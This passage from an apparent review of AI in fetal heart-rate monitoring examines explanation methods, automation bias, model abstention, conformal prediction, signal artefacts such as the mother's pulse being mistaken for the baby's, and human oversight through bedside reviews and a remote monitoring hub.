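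LIME, a widely used program of this kind, makes many altered copies of one case, for example by blanking out parts of an image. It records how the network's score changes for each copy, then fits a simple formula to those changes. It presents the parts with the largest weights in the formula as the explanation. The formula may fit poorly, and the altered copies may look unlike anything in the network's training data.

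*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a study that applied the explanation method LIME to three networks trained to classify brain scans for Alzheimer's disease. All three were more than 82% accurate, but LIME highlighted partly different brain regions for each. The networks may have used different evidence, or the explanations may have been unreliable. A doctor who saw only one of the highlighted scans could not tell which.

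Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect the output, have similar problems. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) note in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* that earlier research found many heatmap methods produce pictures that do not depend on the model they are meant to explain. A heatmap also shows which areas affected the output but not what the model detected there. *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, a review of AI in orthopaedics, warns that a hip-fracture model can appear explainable while relying on something other than the fracture. Similarly, software might highlight a deceleration on a CTG trace when its score came mainly from gaps in the signal.

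A written explanation of a model's output can introduce new errors. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) had a general-purpose language model summarise the results of a separate risk model. Although they instructed it to use only the evidence supplied, it named digestive disease as a concern for a patient whose record showed none. A senior doctor noticed the error.

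An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed. A supplier can test this by changing the highlighted feature. For example, if the software attributes a high score to a prolonged deceleration, the supplier can remove the deceleration from a copy of the recording and score it again. If the explanation is faithful, the score should fall substantially. A buyer should ask for the results of this test on many recordings, since one well-chosen example proves little.

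Developers can also build the explanation into the model. *Testing of Deep Learning Model in Real World Clinical Setting* (2024) describes software that checks whether a fetal ultrasound image shows a standard view. It identifies visible structures, assesses properties relevant to the task, and bases its decision on those properties. In *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025) used concepts that give sonographers feedback they can act on. It is much easier for a sonographer to check whether a structure is visible than to interpret a coloured patch.

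### The Oxford study of gestational age

Even an explanation drawn from the model's own calculation may not help clinicians. Nicolson and colleagues built a model that estimates gestational age, or how far a pregnancy has progressed, from an ultrasound image of the baby's head. It compares parts of the image with parts of its training images and explains its estimate by showing four of these comparisons, which accounted for about 80% of its calculation on average.

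Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated the age from 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart.

| | Alone | With the model's estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Answers within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's estimate helped the clinicians, but they would have been more accurate if they had copied it, since its average error was only 9.4 days.

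The further gain from the explanation could easily be due to chance. Six people improved and four got worse, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. Those ten results give a 95% confidence interval for the average effect that runs from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. Everyone completed the stages in the same order, so practice may also have contributed to the gain.

The participant whose error grew most wrote that it was "interesting" to see how the AI had reached its answer. Another lost interest in the model and stopped revealing its predictions. Nothing the researchers knew about participants before the final stage, including their experience, predicted who would benefit.

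Nicolson and colleagues also measured whether people relied on the model at the right times. Suppose a baby's true age is 210 days and a sonographer first estimates 224. If the model estimates 213, she should move towards it, and not doing so is under-reliance. If the model estimates 240, moving towards it is over-reliance. People responded appropriately in 65.8% of cases with the estimate alone and 69.2% with the explanation, but the difference was not significant. With the explanation, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance.

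The task was artificial, because sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, and have no training in judging gestational age by eye. They may therefore have been less able to spot a bad estimate than in their usual work.

Explanations have worked better where readers can judge the highlighted area themselves. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports two randomised experiments, one with factory workers looking for faulty products and one with radiologists looking for lung lesions. All participants received the same kind of AI score, but those who also had a heatmap performed better. Radiologists know how to assess a suspected lesion once a heatmap points to it, but a sonographer can judge little from seeing that a patch of skull resembles another baby's.

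Marked decelerations should be more useful to a midwife than an abstract heatmap, because she assesses decelerations every day. In the DeepCTG reader study, participants saw such marks together with the probability, so the study could not show which had helped.

### More confidence without proven accuracy

Zhu and colleagues tested a system called AICare with 13 kidney-care staff and trainees and three obstetricians. The obstetricians assessed the risk of preterm birth in women carrying twins or more. AICare showed a risk curve across each patient's visits, a ranked list of risk factors, a written summary and a comparison with other patients. Each participant judged five cases with AICare and five from ordinary records.

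Average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5, and participants found the work less demanding. The researchers compared accuracy only among eight kidney-care staff at one hospital. The staff were right in 72.5% of cases with AICare and 62.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study therefore provides no evidence that the obstetricians became more accurate.

Screen recordings from 12 participants, only three of them junior, showed that senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as junior ones. If that pattern is general, the least experienced clinicians also check the least.

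The obstetricians' complaints are useful for designing maternity displays. One wanted explicit risks at particular stages, such as 28 or 34 weeks, instead of general text. Another thought the comparison with other patients would suit engineers better than clinicians. She also questioned how the software filled in missing values, a check that requires no knowledge of the model's inner workings.

People can also trust an AI more than its explanations justify. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), participants marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Their average trust rating was 7.3 for AI without explanations and 8.8 for AI with them, slightly above the 8.4 they gave their own scoring. The paper interprets this as a strong sign of misplaced trust. A unit should therefore not judge a display by how much staff trust it.

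### How wrong advice affects readers

To measure automation bias, researchers have to give people wrong advice and see whether they follow it. Elnaeem, in a review published in October 2026, knew of no ultrasound experiment that had done this. The best-known figures come from the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. According to *Risks of automation in medicine* (Fournel, Feragen and Tolsgaard, 2026), the study had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI, and 12 of the suggestions were wrong.

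| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

The gap of 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of right advice, because every reading in the comparison came with advice. If those readers would have been right 60% of the time on their own, wrong advice would have lowered their accuracy by 40 points.

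The experiment also used still images, and the advice was wrong in almost a quarter of cases. On a labour ward, a midwife sees the trace change over time and can examine the woman, so she has more chances to notice a mistake, but she may also be tired and caring for someone else. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead even experts, but it cannot show how often this would happen in maternity care.

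A larger experiment, reported by Fournel and colleagues, did include unaided judgements. In it, 457 clinicians diagnosed written cases and were right 73% of the time on their own. Their accuracy rose to 76% with a good model but fell to 62% with a biased one. When they could also see the biased model's explanations, their accuracy was still only 64%.

Experience may offer more protection in some tasks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested the effect of false marks on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the marks and 7 of 30 with them, while very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. The study had only nine readers, too few to justify exempting senior staff from checks.

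People can also ignore good advice. Hildt describes a randomised trial in Copenhagen in which software analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. The software recognised more arrests than the dispatchers, and recognised them faster, but its alerts did not significantly increase the number that dispatchers recognised. Hildt suggests that the lack of an explanation may have contributed, along with poor training and frequent false alerts, but no study has investigated the cause. Clinicians in the DeepCTG reader study also rejected many of the model's correct answers.

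### Do clinicians need reasons?

Advocates of explainable models argue that clinicians cannot answer for a decision they do not understand. Hildt points out that without reasons for an output, clinicians can only choose whether to rely on it. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues against systems that largely replace human decisions and leave people to check the results. It accepts opaque models in roles where a person can still explain the decision. For example, an opaque model might prompt an obstetrician to look at a trace again. She could then justify a caesarean by the decelerations she saw, without referring to the model's score.

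Others think tested performance is enough. Foo and colleagues' comparison with magnesium sulfate, a drug doctors use without fully understanding it, supports this view. Nicolson and colleagues cite researchers who consider rigorous validation a more direct way to achieve the goals of explanation. One participant in the Oxford study wrote that proven accuracy was all the explanation they needed.

The comparison with drugs is weak even for a model with a proven benefit. A drug stays the same when a hospital buys new monitors, but a model's inputs may change. Good average performance also does not help a midwife decide whether the model is wrong about the trace in front of her.

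*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* reviews evidence that people often can't accurately explain their own decisions, and concludes that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. If society accepts an obstetrician's imperfect explanation, it is hard to see why it should reject a model's approximate one.

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, replies that people's explanations and AI explanations work differently. He accepts that people may invent reasons after the event, but once they have given a reason, they often try to think and act in ways that fit it. If an obstetrician says she is waiting because the variability is normal, she and her colleagues have reason to expect her to act if it falls, even if normal variability did not cause her original decision. An explanation program has no such effect on a model, which can disregard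 variability in one case after the program highlighted it in the last. Peters warns that clinicians may nevertheless treat the program's explanation as they would a colleague's.

This is a strong objection to after-the-fact explanations of deep networks, but it does not apply to DeepCTG 1.0, whose weights determine every output. The objection also depends on how consistently people follow their stated reasons. Midwives who apply the same written rules often disagree about variability, so the effect may be too weak in practice to support Peters's argument.

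Performance testing matters more for oversight than explanations do, because it can show whether a model is good enough to use at all, and no explanation can make up for a model that is not. Explanations should be required only if testing shows that they help clinicians catch more errors. A maternity unit that requires them without this test may increase confidence in the model without improving safety.

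### Countermeasures

Fournel and colleagues object to using people as a backup for machines at all. They quote Stephen Casner, who studied airline pilots and concluded that computers should monitor people and alert them when something is wrong. The silent second reader described earlier follows this principle. But the evidence for it comes mainly from flight simulators, and staff still have to judge the software's alerts.

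Staff can record their own judgement before they see the output. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) includes this step, along with checking any disagreement, in what he calls calibrated reliance. He presents calibrated reliance as a concept that nobody has tested as a whole. Nicolson and colleagues cite earlier research in which design features that encouraged people to examine an explanation reduced over-reliance. Neither source provides direct evidence from maternity care.

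Making a judgement before seeing the AI's output does not fully protect people from false reassurance. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. Recording that judgement is still worthwhile because the unit can later count how often staff switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and how often they did the reverse.

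Training is another option, but general lessons about AI seem insufficient. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice still misled doctors trained in AI literacy. Teaching staff the particular model's known errors is more promising, though apparently untested in maternity care. Midwives could practise on traces where the software mistook the mother's pulse for the baby's, missed decelerations or gave a low score to a baby with an infection. They should also see cases where the model was right and experienced colleagues were wrong, or the training may teach them to ignore the model.

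A maternity unit can test whether these ways of showing a model's output help clinicians check it by planting errors, as in the simulated cases described earlier. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, the researchers invented the AI results for a set of chest X-rays, so they knew which were wrong. A unit should not plant false alerts on a working ward, where answering one could take a midwife away from a woman who needs her.

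A handful of planted errors is too few to estimate reliably how often staff catch them. If staff catch eight of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. If they catch 32 of 40, the range narrows to 64% to 91%, assuming the readings are independent. Most outputs in the test should be correct, because staff who expect constant errors will be more suspicious than they are at work. The unit can test two displays on similar sets of cases and keep the one that helps staff catch more errors without rejecting more correct outputs.

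## Detecting cases the model should not judge

Staff will miss some of a model's errors however good the display is, so it helps if the model abstains on cases it is likely to get wrong, giving no output and leaving the case to a person. Automated checks can trigger abstention before the model runs, if the signal is poor or the patient is unlike those in the training data, or afterwards, if the prediction is too uncertain.

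### Lost, halved and doubled signals

The most common fault is lost contact, when the sensor slips or the baby moves away from it. Vullings and van Laar (2020) note in *Non-invasive Fetal Electrocardiography for Intrapartum Cardiotocography* that ultrasound sensors lose the signal particularly in women with a high body mass, during movement and in preterm pregnancies. A model that abstains when the signal is poor will therefore be available less often to some women than to others.

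A simple check is to count missing values. Half an hour of trace at four readings a second should contain 7,200 readings, and the software could abstain if more than 30% are missing. It has to count them in the raw data because monitors smooth over gaps. *Impact of missing electronic fetal monitoring signals on perinatal asphyxia* (Karmakar, Mendis and colleagues, 2025) shows a trace that had lost over 30% of its signal but looked adequate on the clinicians' display.

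In the last hour before birth in 32,242 labours at an Australian hospital, the odds of asphyxia were 58% higher when more than 30% of the signal was missing, after adjustment for other risk factors. A much smaller Czech dataset also showed higher odds. These data can't establish the reason. Gaps may hide a problem from staff, or a baby in trouble may be harder to record. In either case, a woman whose trace is too poor to score is at higher risk than average and needs attention sooner than a woman with a clear, normal trace.

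The monitor can also miscount. If it misses every other beat, a healthy rate of 140 appears as 70, which looks like an emergency. If it counts every beat twice, a dangerously slow rate of 70 appears as a normal 140. Software can look for sudden jumps to half or double the previous rate, but it may miss an error that was there from the start because it has no correct earlier rate for comparison.

### Why the mother's pulse can look reassuring

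A mother's resting pulse is usually slower than her baby's, but pain and effort can raise it into the normal fetal range. It rises again each time she pushes, which looks like an acceleration on the trace, while a baby's heart rate is more likely to fall. If the monitor switches from the baby's heart rate to the mother's, it can therefore show what look like healthy accelerations in place of worrying decelerations.

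When a monitor switches from the baby's heart rate to the mother's, the change can be hard to see. Kiely, Oppenheimer and Dornan (2019), in *Unrecognized maternal heart rate artefact in cases of perinatal mortality*, explain that older monitors tended to leave a break in the trace at the switch. Modern monitors calculate the heart rate from a repeating pattern in the signal and can switch between the two hearts without a break. Two warning signs are a poor or abnormal trace that suddenly becomes normal and heart rate accelerations with every contraction.

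*Intrapartum cardiotocography with simultaneous maternal heart rate registration improves neonatal outcome* (Tarvonen, Markkanen et al., 2024) reproduces one such trace. It shows a steady baseline of 120 beats per minute, then repeated accelerations as the mother pushed, which were probably in her own heart rate. The baby, seen alive on ultrasound two hours earlier, was born with a cord pH of 6.66 and died.

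Kiely and colleagues reviewed 117 baby deaths linked to CTG monitors and reported to the FDA between 2009 and 2019. The monitor had probably recorded the mother's pulse in 47 of them. In 14 of the 47, the baby died after monitoring began, so a correct trace might have prompted earlier action. In another 14, the baby was already dead when monitoring started, and the mother's pulse made it seem alive. These reports can't show how common the problem is, because hospitals do not report every death and may be more likely to report the confusing ones.

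The danger is greatest late in labour. NICE warns that the mother's and baby's heart rates may be harder to tell apart in the second stage, when the baby may also become short of oxygen faster. A model that scores only the fetal trace would be unlikely to flag a run of healthy-looking accelerations, even if they came from the mother. In INFANT, the mother's pulse caused the opposite error by triggering false red alerts. A missed alert is more dangerous than a false one because nothing prompts anyone to check.

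### Recording both heart rates

Many monitors can record the mother's pulse through a finger probe or the contraction sensor and plot it beside the baby's heart rate. If the two rates are too close, the monitor raises a "coincidence" alarm. This check fails if the monitor doubles the mother's pulse, because a pulse of 70 would appear as a fetal rate of 140, too far from 70 to trigger the alarm. Software should therefore also compare the fetal rate with twice the mother's pulse.

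Tarvonen and colleagues compared the outcomes of 213,798 births in the Helsinki area between 2005 and 2023 by the monitoring method in use at birth. The rates below come from their counts.

| | Ultrasound alone | Ultrasound and mother's pulse | Scalp electrode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births | 81,559 | 62,268 | 69,971 |
| Cord pH below 7.00, per 10,000 | 44 | 22 | 19 |
| Neonatal encephalopathy, per 10,000 | 14.0 | 9.5 | 7.1 |

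The odds of encephalopathy were 1.48 times as high when ultrasound was used alone as when both heart rates were recorded (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 2.02). Adjusting for the mother's health, complications of labour and the year of birth made little difference. Adjusting for the year matters because recording both rates became much more common while severe acidaemia was falling anyway.

The University of Helsinki's *Large Finnish study finds that maternal pulse recording during childbirth prevents encephalopathy* overstates the result in its title, because the study did not randomly assign women to a monitoring method. It also excluded caesareans and births with forceps or suction. If recording the mother's pulse helped staff to spot babies in trouble and deliver them in one of those ways, the sickest babies would have been excluded from that group, making the group look healthier than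 it was.

The benefit may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table. Recording the mother's pulse is still worth doing, because it carries almost no risk and often needs no extra sensor.

### CleanCTG: finding and repairing faults

Software can also learn to recognise faults from the fetal trace alone. In *CleanCTG*, Wong, Albert and Jones (2025) began with 81,840 clean ten-minute stretches of trace recorded before labour in Oxford. They added five kinds of fault: halving of the heart rate, doubling of the heart rate, the mother's pulse, missing signal and brief spikes. Because they knew where each fault was, they could train a network to find it.

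CleanCTG examines each minute together with the ten minutes around it and detects which of the five faults are present. It then passes the minute to a separate repair process for each fault. It corrects halving and doubling by multiplying the affected values by 2 or 0.5, respectively. For the others, a trained network estimates the baby's heart rate. A final step selects either the original or the repaired value at each second.

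The network found almost every artificial fault. On 10,190 minutes of real data that clinicians had labelled, its average sensitivity was 83% and its specificity 94%. It was much weaker on spikes, with an AUC of 0.77.

The mother's pulse appeared in 6.6% of the real minutes. If the average figures apply to this fault, then in 1,000 minutes:

contaminated minutes flagged = 66 × 0.834 ≈ 55

good minutes flagged = 934 × 0.058 ≈ 54

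About half the flags would be false, and 11 contaminated minutes would be classed as good. Wong and colleagues cite another network that detected 93% of such contamination with the mother's pulse as an input but only 70% without it, which is another reason to record her pulse.

The repairs are harder to judge because nobody knows the true heart rate behind a fault in a real recording, so the researchers could measure accuracy only on artificial faults. They also ran 933 real recordings through Dawes-Redman, a long-established rule-based program for traces before labour. After repair, the program cleared 82.7% of normal pregnancies, up from 80.7%, and the median time to a decision fell from 18 minutes to 12. The mean fell less, from 22.8 minutes to 20.6. Sensitivity stayed at about 41%. The researchers had excluded recordings in which any minute had lost more than half its signal.

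Nobody has yet tested CleanCTG in live use or during labour, when faults are more frequent and mistakes more urgent. The software can correct a halved heart rate using information in the recording, but when the monitor has picked up the mother's heart rate instead, the baby's is missing and the software can only guess it. A plausible guess could hide a deceleration. A unit should use such software to detect contamination and call a midwife, but should not let a model score the repaired stretch as if it were a measurement.

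### Patients unlike the training data

A perfect signal can still come from a patient the model is not fit to judge.

- **Preterm babies** tend to have a faster baseline and smaller accelerations, so a model trained at term may misread a normal trace. INFANT's results cover only labours from 35 weeks.
- **Twins** can confuse the monitor, which may record one baby twice and miss the other.
- **Fetal arrhythmia**, an abnormal heart rhythm, can produce rates so fast or slow that the monitor halves or doubles them. It is also too rare to appear often in training data.
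- **Other devices and populations** can change the input in ways that staff would not notice.

Large datasets have gaps too. In *PRISM-CTG*, Wong, Shankar and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 250,000 hours of recordings from 51,336 pregnancies, but only 300 of the recordings came from labour. They also discarded training segments with over half the signal missing. The model still outperformed its competitors on Czech and French labours, so an unfamiliar group is a reason to test a model rather than assume it will fail.

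Fetal ultrasound models lose accuracy on outside data. In the studies reviewed in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), the median loss was 6.4 percentage points, and calibration error doubled. Most systems in use could not estimate their own uncertainty.

The simplest safeguard is a list of rules. Before the model runs, the software can check whether the length of the pregnancy, the number of babies, any known arrhythmia and the type of monitor match the cases on which researchers have tested the model. This works only if the records are correct, and it can't catch a difference that nobody thought to list.

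### How software detects an unfamiliar input

One method uses the model's own internal description of each case:

1. A trained network turns every training image or trace into a list of numbers, which places it as a point in a space where similar cases lie close together.
2. A second program learns which regions of that space are crowded and which are nearly empty.
3. The network places each new case in the same space, and the program gives it a high score if few training cases lie nearby.
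4. If the score is above a threshold, the software flags the case and the model abstains.

The unit can set the threshold by running the check on ordinary local cases and deciding what share of them it can review by hand.

*Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (Wong, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) tested this method and seven others on fetal ultrasound. Networks that recognised standard views became less accurate on images from another site, and less accurate still on images from simpler scanners in Africa. Scores from a network trained to identify the scanner were best for detecting these unfamiliar images, but scores from a network trained on the views worked better for deciding when the view-recognition model should abstain.

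The reason is probably that an unusual-looking image can be easy to classify and a familiar-looking one hard. A supplier's evidence that its software detects unfamiliar images therefore doesn't show that the model abstains on cases it would get wrong, and buyers should ask for results on both.

Unusual traces may also come from the sickest babies. Silva, Joiner and colleagues trained software to find anomalies in the traces of 44 babies born with acidaemia (*Longitudinal fetal heart rate analysis identifies neonates with metabolic acidemia*). It labelled as abnormal 73% of the 90-minute windows from the 22 babies who needed cooling, and 5% of those from the 22 who did not. With so few babies, the true gap could be much smaller. Even so, a unit that sets unfamiliar traces aside for later review could delay help for the babies who most need it.

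### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction limits how often a model rules out the true answer. Instead of always giving one answer, the model may give a set of possible answers. A unit that wants the set to contain the truth at least 90% of the time would proceed as follows:

1. Collect cases with known outcomes that the model did not train on, for example 99 labours.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
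3. Put the scores in order and take number (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here n is 99 and α, the permitted error rate, is 0.1, so this is the 90th score. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For each new labour, keep every answer whose own score is 0.70 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 30%.

If the model gives a new baby a 12% probability of acidaemia, only "no acidaemia" stays in the set. At 40%, both answers stay, so the model abstains and a clinician decides. A stricter cut-off may exclude both answers, and that case should also go to a clinician.

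As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) sets out, the guarantee is:

P(true answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds however poor the model is, provided that new patients resemble those in step 1. It no longer applies if the hospital buys different monitors or starts to admit more preterm labours, or if there is gradual drift after the model goes live.

The guarantee is also an average over all patients. Suppose that 115 of 1,000 babies have acidaemia. A model whose sets include the truth for all 885 healthy babies and only 15 of the affected ones reaches 90%, although it wrongly rules out acidaemia in the other 100. Calibrating separately for affected and unaffected babies fixes this, but it requires enough affected babies. With fewer than nine, the method can never rule out acidaemia at the 90% level.

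Nine would still be too few in practice. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) point out that the guarantee also averages over many possible calibration samples, whereas a hospital normally calibrates once. They tested this on images of bowel tissue with a coverage target of 90%. With ten calibration cases, 19% of the samples gave less than 85% coverage, but with 200 cases the shortfall disappeared. At the rate of acidaemia above, a unit would need about 1,740 births to collect 200 affected babies. For encephalopathy, which affects roughly one in 1,000 births, it would need about 200,000.

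A model can even meet the target without being useful. Adetunji (2026), in *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction*, tried to predict preterm birth from the electrical activity of the womb in 300 recordings. The model's AUC was 0.49, no better than chance, yet its coverage was 89.7%. It achieved this by abstaining in 72.7% of cases, which all count as covered because the set contains both answers:

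coverage = 0.727 + (0.273 × 0.624) ≈ 0.897

When the model gave a single answer, it was right only 62.4% of the time, while predicting a full-term birth for everyone would have been right 87% of the time. A buyer told that a model has "90% guaranteed coverage" should therefore ask how often it abstains and how accurate it is when it answers.

### When abstention reduces errors

In an invented example, a model judges 1,000 traces and is right on 80%, so it makes 200 errors. The supplier then lets it leave the 200 traces where its confidence is lowest to clinicians. The model is right on 86% of the remaining 800, so it makes 112 errors.

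| | Model's errors | Clinicians' errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges everything | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Clinicians are right on 54% of withheld traces | 112 | 92 | 204 |
| Clinicians are right on 70% of withheld traces | 112 | 60 | 172 |

The supplier could truthfully advertise a rise in accuracy from 80% to 86%, even if the total number of errors had gone up. The model would have made 88 errors on the withheld traces, so it would have been right on 56% of them. Abstention reduces the total number of errors only if clinicians are right on more than 56% of those same traces, and their average accuracy on all traces doesn't show whether they are.

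Clinicians may well do no better than the model on cases it should not judge. In the DeepCTG reader study, unaided clinicians were right 54% of the time on a mixture of traces, and traces that are difficult for a model may also be difficult for people. A clinician who only rereads the same trace has little advantage over the model.

When the model abstains, clinicians can improve their chances of judging the case correctly by getting new information, such as a signal from a scalp electrode. A unit should therefore link each of the model's reasons for abstaining to a specific action.

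### What the screen should show

If a model abstains and the screen goes blank, a busy midwife may assume that all is well. Leaving the last green result on display is worse. No published study appears to have compared ways of displaying abstention in maternity care, but the deaths that Kiely and colleagues reviewed show how a warning can fail.

Two major manufacturers mark a possible mix-up of heart rates with a symbol, a question mark on one make and two overlapping hearts on the other. In one case, staff ignored the question marks or did not understand them. In another, obstetricians said they had not read the manual and did not know what the symbols meant. In a third, someone silenced the alarms by hand. In eight of the 14 cases in which a baby died after monitoring began, the manufacturer concluded that staff should have responded better to the alarms. Manufacturers have an interest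 in blaming users, and a symbol that obstetricians can't interpret is also a design fault.

The screen should therefore give the reason in words and tell staff what to do next. These messages are suggestions that a unit would need to test with its own staff:

| Reason for abstaining | Message | First action |
|---|---|---|
| Lost contact | "No reliable fetal heart rate since 14:20" | Move the sensor and find the baby's heartbeat |
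| The two heart rates match | "This may be the mother's pulse. Baby not confirmed" | Check her pulse, then use ultrasound or a scalp electrode |
| Sudden halving or doubling | "Heart rate may be wrong by a factor of two" | Check the baby's heart with ultrasound |
| Patient outside the tested group | "Not tested before 35 weeks. No score available" | Read the trace by the usual rules, without the software |
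| Unfamiliar or uncertain trace | "Software cannot assess this trace. Review now" | Examine the mother and ask a second clinician to review |

The message should be in a colour that staff can't confuse with a normal result, and it should appear on the central display as well as at the bedside. The software should remove the old score or mark it clearly with the time it was calculated. If staff silence the sound, the message should stay on screen until the signal is reliable again or a clinician records how they checked the baby.

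Brief gaps in the signal should not trigger an audible alarm. Just over a quarter of the minutes of real recordings in the CleanCTG study had some missing signal, and an alarm for each would add to alarm fatigue. A running figure, such as "38% of signal lost in the last 30 minutes", would let a midwife see the loss building up before the model has to abstain.

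## Watching labours in real time and getting a response

When a model raises an alert or abstains, the midwife may be out of the room or busy with the mother, so many maternity units have a second person check the traces. That person can visit the bedside at set intervals, or watch many labours at once from a remote hub where software picks out the most worrying ones.

### "Fresh eyes" at the bedside

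British guidance relies on bedside visits. NICE (2022) recommends that the second clinician review each hourly assessment in person before the next one. NHS England's *Saving babies’ lives*, a set of practices for reducing stillbirths and newborn deaths, recommends a separate review at least hourly during CTG monitoring, or at least every four hours when midwives listen to the baby's heart at intervals instead. An obstetrician's ward round can count as a review.

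The two rules differ slightly. Under NICE's wording, a colleague could review the 10:00 assessment at 10:05 and the 11:00 assessment at 11:55, which leaves 110 minutes between visits. A unit that wants reviews an hour apart should set times for the reviews as well as the assessments.

Fresh eyes reviews are based on professional consensus. According to NICE, fetal blood sampling was the only topic on which it reviewed the evidence for the 2022 guideline. Fresh eyes reviews are still sensible, because the reviewer can examine the mother, notice a slipped sensor and start treatment at once. These reviews also still work when the software fails.

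The main drawback is the time reviews take. If a review takes five minutes, twelve women on CTG need an hour of a second clinician's time every hour. The reviewer is often another midwife, who has to leave the woman she is caring for, although NICE also wants a midwife to stay with each woman throughout labour. Under that pressure, a reviewer can end up signing without properly checking the trace. Reviewers should grade the trace before they hear their colleague's reading.

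### How a hub divides the work

In a hub, software first analyses every trace and colours or reorders the list of labours so that the most worrying ones stand out. An experienced nurse with no patients of her own then examines those traces, reads the women's records and phones the ward if necessary.

A rough formula gives the number of traces a hub will have on screen at an average moment:

traces = births per year × hours of monitoring per birth / 8,760

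The last figure is the number of hours in a year. With 9,000 births a year and 12 hours of monitoring for each, the hub would have about 12 traces running on average and perhaps 20 at busy times.

| | "Fresh eyes" | Remote hub |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | A second clinician on the unit | A few experienced nurses or doctors elsewhere |
| How often | About once an hour | Continuously, though attention follows the flags |
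| What they can examine | The woman, the trace and the notes | The trace and the electronic record |
| What they can do | Start treatment | Phone someone who can |
| Most likely gap | A baby who deteriorates between visits | A baby whose trace the software ranks low |

Because the gaps differ, a hub is a poor replacement for bedside review but could be a useful addition to it.

### OB HUB in Denver

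Two hospitals in Denver, Colorado, which together handled more than 6,000 births a year, tested a hub called OB HUB for six months in 2021. Both had recently had a bad outcome that managers attributed to poor reading and handling of a trace, even though staff had regular training, emergency drills and team discussions of traces every four hours. About a fifth of the night nurses had less than two years' experience on a labour ward.

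The hub used PeriWatch Vigilance from PeriGen, the company that supplied the software in Malawi. American hospitals sort traces into Category I (normal), Category III (clearly abnormal) and Category II (everything between). The software flagged traces that had shown worrying Category II or Category III features for 30 minutes. The features were changes in variability, repeated decelerations and contractions that came too often, in various combinations. The hub nurses then followed these steps:

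1. Examine the trace and decide whether the alert is accurate.
2. If the baby may need help, open the mother's record to find out whether the bedside team has recognised the problem and started treatment.
3. Phone the bedside nurse if the record shows no response within 30 minutes, or if more treatment seems necessary, and discuss the trace and the plan.
4. If appropriate, call the charge nurse, who runs the shift.
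5. If appropriate, start the chain of command, which takes the concern to more senior staff, or call a "Code EFM", which summons the whole team for an emergency assessment.

If the hub nurse waited the full 30 minutes for an entry in the record, a trace could be abnormal for an hour before anyone phoned. That delay might be tolerable for a slow loss of variability, but it would be far too long for a sudden, lasting fall in heart rate, for which NICE tells staff to speed up the birth after nine minutes, or sooner if there are significant risk factors. A hub with these rules can help with slow deterioration, but the unit still needs bedside alarms for emergencies.

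The nurses worked in a hub beside the labour ward of one of the hospitals. They had an average of 19 years' experience and attended a four-hour training session. They worked six-hour shifts, with standing desks and exercise equipment to help them stay alert. Each shift was meant to have one nurse from each hospital. During the pandemic, managers often had to send hub nurses back to the wards, and about 10% of shifts had nobody in the hub.

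The budget of $385,000 covered computers, software and salaries. That is about $150 for each birth included in the results.

| | Six months before | Six months with the hub |
|---|---|---|
| Births at 37 weeks or later | 2,407 | 2,582 |
| Babies cooled for suspected brain injury | 6 (0.25%) | 2 (0.08%) |
| Cord pH below 7.00 | 4 (0.17%) | 3 (0.12%) |
| Cord pH 7.00 to 7.09 | 29 (1.20%) | 45 (1.74%) |
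| Emergency or urgent caesareans | 152 (6.3%) | 169 (6.5%) |
| All caesareans | 671 (27.9%) | 752 (29.1%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For cooling, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 94% to a rise of about 54%. The rise in babies with a pH of 7.00 to 7.09 is about equally likely to be chance, so any account that cites the fall in cooling as promising should also cite that rise.

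The results include babies born while the hub was empty, which would have slightly diluted any benefit. Both hospitals also had high nurse turnover, and a new class of trainee doctors arrived partway through.

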